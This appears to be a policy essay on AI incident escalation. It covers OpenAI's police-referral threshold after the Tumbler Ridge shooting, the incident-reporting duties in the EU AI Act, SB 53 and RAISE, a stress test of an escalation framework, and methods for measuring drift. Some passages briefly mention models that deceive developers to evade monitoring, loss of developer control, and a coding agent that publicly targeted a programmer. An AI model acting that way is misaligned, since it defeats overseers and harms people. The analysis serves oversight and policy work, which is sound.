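O'Leary's letter implies but does not state that the old rule required a target, a means and a time. Neither the spokesperson's wording nor Gizmodo's summary of an earlier OpenAI post includes any of the three. The summary says that a reviewer who finds an imminent threat to others "can report them to law enforcement". On that description, staff were allowed but not required to make a referral, so the rule was not yet an escalation threshold.

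OpenAI's rule for reporting users to the police was probably strict in practice. The conversations were worrying enough for OpenAI to ban the account and, reportedly, for a dozen people to debate them, but they did not meet the threshold for a referral. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria.

One case can't show how OpenAI treated the others, and outsiders know about this one only because it ended in a massacre. Reviewers in June 2025 may have seen many similar accounts whose users never hurt anyone. The number of referrals OpenAI made to police that year would help, but the available figures count requests that authorities made to the company. OpenAI reported receiving ten emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosing data in response to one.

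### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", so at least some of that work came before the attack. The letter does not mention a review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. When an organisation lowers a threshold, it should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one, since some will now qualify. If the new criteria were in force before February, such a check might have led OpenAI to report this account to the police before the attack.

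In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the whole process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation. Trained reviewers read it in context and may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria" to assess the overall risk. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

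This wording is firmer than the earlier "can report" because it commits OpenAI to act. However, it formally keeps the "imminent" test, and the flexibility applies to the evidence staff may rely on. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, so it must now be reading "imminent" more loosely than it did in June 2025.

The April statement contains three of the five parts of an escalation rule: a condition, a recipient and an action. It gives no deadline for deciding and doesn't describe what record staff must keep or say who makes the final decision. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* accepted that sharing information with the police raises privacy concerns, but criticised OpenAI for revealing so little about how the system works. Keeping the exact criteria secret is defensible, since publishing them could help people avoid detection, but this doesn't justify withholding a deadline or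 the job title of the person who decides.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter. The company also did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest or charge.

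OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week, so 200 referrals in a quarter is roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. The threshold is therefore still high in absolute terms. Whether it is in the right place depends on how many of the people referred were dangerous, and OpenAI has not released that figure. If 150 of the 200 were dangerous, the threshold may be too high, because many slightly less alarming cases would probably be dangerous too. If only two were, the police may be spending most of their time on these referrals investigating people who posed no threat.

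OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular metrics, such as referrals by country. OpenAI could easily publish counts, since its *Trust & transparency* page already gives one for child safety reports to a US clearing house (126,597 in the first half of 2026). An error rate would be harder because the police would have to share what they found. Even a sample of 50 referrals followed up after six months would be far more informative than the total.

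Missed cases matter at least as much. When someone commits serious violence and is found to have used ChatGPT, OpenAI could check whether its systems had flagged the account and, if so, at which stage the case stopped. The report could then give the number of missed cases alongside the number of referrals.

### The dispute over a duty to warn

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September. The province claims that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The duty to warn at the centre of the case has never applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

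*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist", and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

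People confide in ChatGPT, and in this case human staff had read the conversations, so in that respect the therapist comparison is stronger than OpenAI's reply suggests. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, whereas a reviewer has only a transcript that may be fiction. A legal duty to report could also backfire if it applied only to accounts that staff had reviewed, because a company could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer of them. A court or legislature that wanted such a duty would also need to require companies to review accounts.

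Outsiders have also had trouble getting records from OpenAI. *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (La Presse Canadienne, 2026) reports that the company did not comply when British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked about its policies, its practices and ChatGPT's interactions with the user. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation is mainly about how ChatGPT uses personal data in its replies and whether those replies might influence behaviour, so it may not resolve the argument over the referral.

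The chat logs should become public sooner, because on 3 December a US federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The logs should help readers judge how specific the threats were, but they will not show what OpenAI's staff said to each other or who made the decision.

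### Should the bar be lower?

One argument for a lower bar is that missing an attacker can do more harm than making a mistaken referral, since an attacker may kill several people. A referral also differs from an arrest, because the police can check it against information that OpenAI lacks. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, mentions earlier police welfare checks in this case and a temporary seizure of weapons. If that is right, the conversations might have meant much more to the local police than to a reviewer in California. It would also be a reason to doubt the province's claim that one call could have prevented the attack, because the police already knew of the user and their earlier checks had not prevented it.

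Privacy is the most general argument against a low reporting threshold. People use ChatGPT to write crime fiction, to ask about the news and to voice anger they will never act on. If they expect a stranger to pass their words to the police, some will stop using it in these ways, including people in distress whom a calm reply might have helped. The harm from a false accusation also depends on which police force receives it. A threshold that is reasonable in Canada may be much too low in a country where officers beat suspects.

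A lower bar could also overwhelm the police. If OpenAI referred one in every million weekly users, it would make about 900 referrals a week, compared with about 15 in the third quarter. If most were false alarms, officers could develop alert fatigue.

A Brazilian case that OpenAI linked to as evidence of success shows why the argument is hard to settle. According to Rijo's summary of a news report that cites the BBC, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's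 replies.

The dates imply an arrest around 20 June, so the referral behind it could not have been one of the 200 or so in the third quarter. That referral may have saved a child, but if the accusation is false, a man lost nearly two months of freedom over things he typed. The lawyer's objection holds whether or not the accusation is true, because the same sentence can mean different things in a story the chatbot is helping to write and in a reply to a question about how the user feels. Referrals should therefore include both sides of the conversation.

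When OpenAI is about to ban someone who has made a credible threat to kill, it should probably drop the requirement that the threat be imminent, since it may have no later chance to act. It could still keep a high bar for emergency calls and send credible but less urgent threats to a police unit that assesses them before anyone visits. Where the danger is mainly to the user, or the user is a minor, it may be better to tell a parent or a contact the user has chosen.

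### Who can overrule a reviewer

Managers should sometimes overrule reviewers, because a reviewer who has spent hours on one alarming account may not know that fifty similar ones came to nothing, and someone who sees all the cases can keep the decisions consistent. But a manager may also worry about publicity or users' trust in the product, and this can raise the threshold for reporting without anyone admitting it. Even on Kwon's account, the investigators and the legal department report to the chief strategy officer. Commercial influence on the June 2025 decision would be easier to rule out if the final decision lay with someone who had no responsibility for the company's strategy or image, though the reporting line does not show that there was any.

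Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond the underlying problem is that "the only people looking at safety systems" also profit from the technology. Marple wants an independent authority over AI companies. Such an authority could not read every flagged conversation in time, but it could set the criteria for reporting users and inspect a sample of decisions afterwards.

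A reasonable internal rule would let trained investigators contact the police themselves when a threat appears urgent. In other cases, a manager could reject their recommendation to refer a user only with the agreement of a second person who has training in threat assessment and no role in public relations or sales. The two would have to decide within, say, 24 hours, and if they disagreed, the referral would go ahead. An objection from a single reviewer would trigger a second look but not force a referral, since in a group of twelve someone will often be worried. These requirements would make it harder to decline a referral than to approve one, which would produce more false referrals, so the company would have to audit the referrals it made as well as those it refused.

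For each decision not to report a user, OpenAI should record which part of the test the case failed, what the reviewers recommended, who overruled them and why. "Credible but not imminent" would be a useful entry, because staff could search for it whenever the criteria changed. The record would contain sensitive details about someone who may have done nothing wrong, so few people should have access to it and OpenAI should delete it after a fixed period, which would have to be longer than eight months.

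## Incident reporting rules, near misses and harm that accumulates

OpenAI chose its own threshold for reporting a user to the police, but for some other events the law sets the threshold, and a company must tell a public authority when an event meets it. These are the main duties written specifically for AI, as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
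| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Already applies |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
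| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Most of these duties depend on someone being able to trace harm to a particular event, so they work better for sudden, severe failures than for small harms that add up.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the list:

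- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report these incidents to the national market surveillance authority. A provider is whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name, and high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are the latest a report can be filed, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that still lacks the facts can file an incomplete report first. It must then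 investigate and take corrective action, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes without first telling the authority.

This has all five parts of an escalation rule, but the condition is hard to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to make it more precise. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, even when the harm results from a person's actions, such as those of a doctor who relies on a misread scan. Serious harm to health includes a psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning. To count as serious, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

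The draft is narrower than the Act on fundamental rights. The Act counts any breach of the relevant obligations, whereas the draft would require a report only for breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. However, a system could then treat one person illegally without anyone having to report it, and the draft doesn't say how many people must be affected for a breach to count as large-scale.

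The start date is also not entirely clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It does not postpone Article 73 by name, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 73 probably covers no systems until those rules apply. Most systems already on the market when they apply will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

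Article 55 sets a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review. The scope of this duty is uncertain. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act had required a report that OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A developer in doubt has good reason to report, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing,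 according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
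- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Failing to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

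SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

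Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, present the 50 people and $1 billion as SB 53's thresholds in general, but one injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. They also cite section 1107 of the Labor Code, where a slightly broader definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection. The reporting duty is in sections 22757.11 and 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. They say a theft of weights can qualify through property damage, but that is true only under the Labor Code definition. If thieves used stolen weights to take $50 million from bank accounts without injuring anyone, the clause on weights would not require a report.

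The paper's main criticism of SB 53 still holds after these corrections. Its example, a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, would probably still go unreported because psychological harm is not obviously "bodily injury".

Sidhu and colleagues report that New York's final RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the 72-hour deadline and the start date, and puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

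### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They first built their own framework from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health and finance. It sorts incidents into three groups: escalate, meaning that countries need to coordinate a response; alert, meaning that they should share information or offer support; and discard. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

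1. Did AI help cause the event? If not, discard it.
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, discard it.
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate without waiting for harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
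5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems or countries may share?

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking when each would have triggered escalation and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

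| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
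| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI does not report the Tumbler Ridge user | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Grouped, cross-border and irreversible |
| A Russian network seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Grouped, cross-border and irreversible |

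The framework worked best on incidents like the espionage case, which had a definite start and a clear role for AI. The results for the Grok images and the psychological harm are less secure. An incident needs severity level 4 to pass the fifth criterion, but neither case reached that level in any category of harm on the paper's numerical scale. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no method for combining scores. The researchers seem to have escalated these cases based on their own judgement of the total harm. They may well be right, but someone else applying the written criteria could discard both.

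The Tumbler Ridge shooting is excluded because the researchers treat ChatGPT as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as a cause of it. That could change if the chat logs or the Canadian privacy investigation show that ChatGPT's replies influenced the user. Even if they don't, a regulator would want to know about an AI company's failure to pass on a warning, and a rule that first requires AI to have caused the harm will miss it. A regulator could close this gap by listing a separate reportable event, such as serious violence by a user whose account the company had flagged but not reported.

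The walkthrough is a limited test of the framework. Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. For example, assessors might disagree about the coding agent. Loss of the developer's control should trigger immediate escalation, but nobody has identified the agent's operator, so it is hard to say whether anyone lost control of it. The sample also contains no ordinary, harmless events, so the test cannot measure false alarms. A rule that escalated everything would have caught all five serious cases. The researchers ran the incidents through their own framework but not through the EU AI Act or SB 53, so their criticism of those laws rests on reading them as they stood in April 2026.

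From that reading, they identified four design patterns that they expect to cause missed incidents. The laws mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, assess incidents one at a time, rely on legal tests that developers can't measure in their own data, and focus on distinct events even where harm is continuous.

### Waiting for harm, and near misses

A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never find out what that person did next. If developers must report only confirmed harm, this developer may never have to report. Gomez and colleagues would require earlier escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the warning and the eventual harm. They point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The only comparable trigger they find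 in the two AI laws is SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers.

Neither law includes a general duty to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues show that definitions of an incident vary outside the law. The public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard".

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters with the same cause. In the Moltbook case, security researchers got into the exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. If criminals found one in every 50 such databases before someone secured it, a regulator that heard only about harm would receive one report for every 50 chances to warn other companies about the same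 mistake.

The drawback is that somebody has to read the other 49 reports, and almost any error "could have" caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider mandatory reporting may burden both companies and authorities. A sensible limit, based on the eighth criterion in the stress test, is to report a near miss only if it reveals a fault that other systems may share. At the benefits agency, a badly worded answer that an adviser corrects in time would stay in the team's log. The agency would report an outdated income limit in a database that three other agencies use, even if no claimant had yet lost money.

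Companies also need a reason to report what nobody else can see. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers hold nearly all the early evidence but have the least incentive to share it. Aviation deals with this by investigating near misses without assigning blame. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which makes reporting less embarrassing. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so it does not depend entirely on the companies.

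### Grouping incidents that share a cause

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might rate level 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together reach level 4 or 5. SB 53 has no provision for adding up such cases, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to harm from "a single incident".

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of banks and other financial firms, takes a different approach. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, firms must group related incidents that share a root cause. DORA also sets numerical limits on several dimensions:

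- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- two or more EU member states affected
- a financial impact above €100,000

Suppose a bank with two million clients suffers three outages from the same faulty update, each affecting a different 40,000 clients. No single outage exceeds either limit on the number of clients affected, but together they affect 120,000, which exceeds the limit of 100,000.

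DORA's limits are more practical than the AI Act's test on fundamental rights or SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk, because a bank can check them within hours from records it already keeps. To apply the AI Act's test, a developer first has to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and find a sign of the breach in its own data. SB 53's figures are easy to count but extremely high. Limits like DORA's would be harder to set for a chatbot, because bad advice is less noticeable than an outage.

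The AI Act is less focused on individual cases than the stress test implies. The same unlawful practice occurring at the same time in at least three member states can count as a widespread infringement. The draft guidance on rights focuses on large-scale harm, and one of its examples is a biometric system that "frequently" misidentifies people from some ethnic groups. But the Act has no method for adding up small cases. National authorities must pass every serious incident to the Commission, which could then spot a shared cause, but cases too small to be serious incidents never enter that process.

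Any rule for grouping errors into incidents depends on what counts as the same cause. "The chatbot gave bad advice" would put every error into one incident, while "the chatbot used last year's income limit" identifies something that staff can fix. Gomez and colleagues sort causes into technical faults, capabilities of the model and the context of use, and give each a different time window. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments.

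### Standing conditions

A standing condition is continuing low-level harm spread over many people, with no single event that starts or ends it and no separate incidents to group. The main example in the stress test is OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues put this at around 500,000 people. They include suicidal thoughts in the figure, but OpenAI counted signs of suicidal planning separately. With 900 million weekly users, an unchanged rate of 0.07% would mean 630,000 people.

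Some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and some of them use chatbots, so the estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of these people ill. Regulators should care about the number of extra or worsened cases, which OpenAI's figure does not measure. Gomez and colleagues describe standing conditions as harm that is already happening, but the evidence they cite for this example does not support so strong a claim. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000, with an increase between late 2024 and late 2025, but this is again a measure of potential harm.

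Suppose, however, that a chatbot does raise the number of people who have a psychotic episode this year, from 700 to 1,000 among a million users. For any one of those 1,000 people, the chance that the chatbot caused the episode is 30%. If the law requires that the chatbot more likely than not caused the episode, none of the cases is reportable, even though the chatbot caused 300 of them. If a "reasonable likelihood" is enough and 30% qualifies, all 1,000 are reportable, including the 700 that would have happened anyway. The Commission's draft uses both phrases and does not specify which one applies.

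Gomez and colleagues found the same all-or-nothing problem in their own framework. Continuous, worldwide harm always meets the framework's criteria for cross-border spread. An assessor must then either escalate permanently, which makes escalation meaningless, or never escalate, which hides the harm.

### Escalating on a change in the rate

Their solution is to monitor the rate of harm and escalate when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "signs of psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" measure different things. Developers would then measure the rates continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set tolerances so that a spike, a sustained increase or a rate above a fixed level triggers a report. The order matters because a threshold can't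 be applied until the harm has been defined and the data collected.

In this invented example, the trigger relies on change alone. Three chatbots each have 100 million weekly users, and each company must escalate when the rate of some harm rises more than 20% above its baseline.

| Chatbot | Rate of harm | People affected each week at the end | Escalates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steady at 0.07% | 70,000 | No |
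| B | Rises from 0.010% to 0.013% in a month | 13,000 | Yes |
| C | Starts at 0.07% and rises by 2% of itself each month for two years, with a new baseline every quarter | About 113,000 | No |

Only the least harmful chatbot triggers escalation. Chatbot C does not, because its rate rises by only 6% from one baseline to the next. Measured against the original baseline, it would have triggered escalation in the tenth month. Statistical alarms that add up small changes could detect the trend sooner.

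A measured rate can also change when nothing has changed for users. If a company improves its detector so that it finds 80% of the relevant conversations instead of 50%, the measured rate rises by 60%. The rule would then penalise the company for improving its detection. To avoid this, the company should run the new detector on a stored sample of old conversations and recalculate the baseline before comparing rates.

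Even a real increase does not prove that the chatbot is responsible, since a frightening news event or a new group of users could have the same effect. When a company updates a model, it can test this by giving the new version to a random half of users. If each half contains ten million people, and 0.09% of those with the new version show signs of psychosis compared with 0.07% of the rest, the difference is 2,000 people, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company would then know that the update had made a difference, although nobody could identify which 2,000 people it had affected.

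Chatbot A is the hardest case for the proposal. Its rate is high from the start and never changes, so a trigger based on change would never be set off, however long the harm continued. Such a trigger also rewards a company for having a bad baseline. If the number of users doubles, so does the number of people affected, but the rate stays the same. Gomez and colleagues invite this objection by saying that the useful trigger is an abnormal change and not the presence of harm. But their list of triggers also includes crossing a fixed level, and the Bank of England's "impact tolerances", which they cite as a precedent, are fixed limits on how much disruption is acceptable.

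A workable rule would therefore need both a limit on how much the rate can change and a ceiling on the rate itself. The ceiling should come from a regulator, or at least from a comparison with similar products, not from the company's own history. With a ceiling of 0.05%, chatbot A would exceed it every week, which brings back the problem of permanent escalation. The rule could avoid this by requiring a single decision when the rate first exceeds the ceiling. A named executive would have to either restrict the product, or commit to a lower rate by a certain date and explain why the product should stay available until then. If the company missed that date, the case would escalate again, to the board or the regulator.

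## How gradual drift is measured and a tolerance set

Chatbot C's rate of harm rose for two years without triggering its alarm, because each quarter's rise was small. To catch this kind of drift, an organisation needs a way to measure it, a fixed baseline and a drift tolerance.

### Three kinds of drift

An AI system can drift because its inputs change. If a large employer closes, a benefits chatbot gets more questions about redundancy and fewer about pensions. It still answers any given question as it did before, but it may be worse at the questions it now gets more often. Researchers call this virtual drift or covariate shift.

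The link between inputs and correct answers can also change. If the government raises the income limit for a benefit, people ask the same questions as last month and get the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong. This is called real drift, or concept drift. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) cites the change in consumer behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, and notes that real and virtual drift often occur together.

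The system's behaviour can also change, for instance when the supplier of a language model updates it without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two rounds of tests on a version of ChatGPT-5 that developers accessed under the same name both times. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a user's delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio of harmful to helpful behaviour was about one to ten. Although this change was an improvement, a developer who had tested the model only in August would have known little about how it behaved in October.

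An organisation can detect changed inputs by counting the questions on each topic, without knowing the correct answers. It can detect changed behaviour by sending the same questions every week and comparing the replies, although someone still has to judge whether the new replies are worse. A changed link between inputs and correct answers is harder to detect. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explains that if the inputs stay the same, nobody can find this change without the correct answers. The agency's advisers would notice a new income limit only if they checked answers against the current rules rather than last year's manual. It would be quicker to have someone who follows new legislation rerun the affected questions on the day a rule changes.

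The right repair depends on the kind of drift. According to *What Changed?* (2026), a model should be retrained when the link between inputs and labels has changed, but when only the inputs have changed, retraining wastes labelled data and can make the model's probabilities less accurate. Common detectors don't help with this choice. Those that track errors classify every alarm as a changed link, and those that track inputs miss a changed link if the inputs stay the same.

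*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates two problems in models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so the model predicts too few early repayments overall. It may still be right about which borrowers are most likely to repay early, in which case the bank only needs to adjust the level of its predictions. But if the link between the model's scores and actual early repayments has weakened, the bank needs to review the model itself.

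Xu tested this on loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac between 2016 and 2025, using one model updated each January and another unchanged since 2015. The alarm for the overall level went off for both models in January 2018. The alarm for a link weaker than a tolerance fixed in advance never went off for either. A more sensitive test, which looks for any change in the link, found a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018. The link in that model had therefore probably weakened, but there was no strong evidence that it had passed the tolerance. A monitoring team needs to know whether its alarm detects a change in the overall level, any change in the link, or a link weaker than the tolerance.

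### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure changed inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into bins, such as bands of credit score, and compares each bin's current share with its share at the baseline:

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is a bin's baseline share, a is its current share and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the benefits agency sorts conversations into four topics that each made up a quarter of the total at launch.

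| Topic | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Housing | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Disability | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Redundancy | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |

The products add up to about 0.23. The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so a fall in one bin cannot cancel a rise in another.

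By custom, an index below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these limits to an example that Lewis published in 1994, and note that researchers and practitioners have acknowledged that the limits are arbitrary. Other fields have adjusted them, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, counts anything above 0.2 as a significant change. The chatbot's 0.23 would therefore be significant by the medical limit but only call for investigation by the banking one.

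Fixed limits also don't adjust for the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten equal bins, with no change in the underlying population. Chance alone pushed the index to 0.25 or more about 24% of the time. With 500 cases and a moderate real shift (a true index of 0.1), the measured index reached 0.25 only about three times in 10,000. The problem with small samples matters in practice because some bank portfolios contain fewer than 100 borrowers.

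Potgieter and colleagues treat both results as failures of the customary limits. The first is clearly a failure, since a bank might rebuild a good model because of noise. The second is less clearly one, because with 500 cases the index is usually close to its true value of 0.1, and a limit of 0.25 is meant to let a shift of that size pass. Whether it should pass depends on how much harm the shift does, which the index does not measure.

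Suppose the chatbot's error rates are 0.05% on pensions, 0.10% on housing, 0.20% on disability and 0.45% on redundancy. With equal shares, the average is the baseline of 0.2%, or 200 wrong answers a week. The new mix of questions raises it to 0.265%, or 265 wrong answers. If the mix had moved the opposite way, with 40% of questions on pensions and 10% on redundancy, the index would also have been 0.23, but wrong answers would have fallen to 135. If the income limit changed while the mix of topics stayed the same, the index would be zero however many people got bad advice.

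### Adding up small deviations

A control chart plots a measurement over time and signals when it crosses a limit. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, judges each point separately, so it can miss a small rise that persists. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, describes the usual remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For detecting a rise, the chart keeps a running total:

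new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + measurement − baseline − k)

The allowance k is usually half the rise that the organisation wants to detect. It pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. The total never goes below zero, so good results last year cannot hide a deterioration this year. The chart signals when the total reaches a limit, h.

This chart can catch a chatbot that gives seven wrong answers in every weekly sample, which the agency's escalation threshold of eight misses. The baseline is four wrong answers in 2,000. If the agency wants to detect a rise to six, k is one, so each week the chart adds the number of wrong answers minus five to a running total. With seven wrong answers every week, the total goes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If h is 10, the alarm goes off in week five.

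A limit that produces fewer false alarms also takes longer to detect drift. The figures are approximate averages for the agency's samples, assuming that the weekly count varies only by chance.

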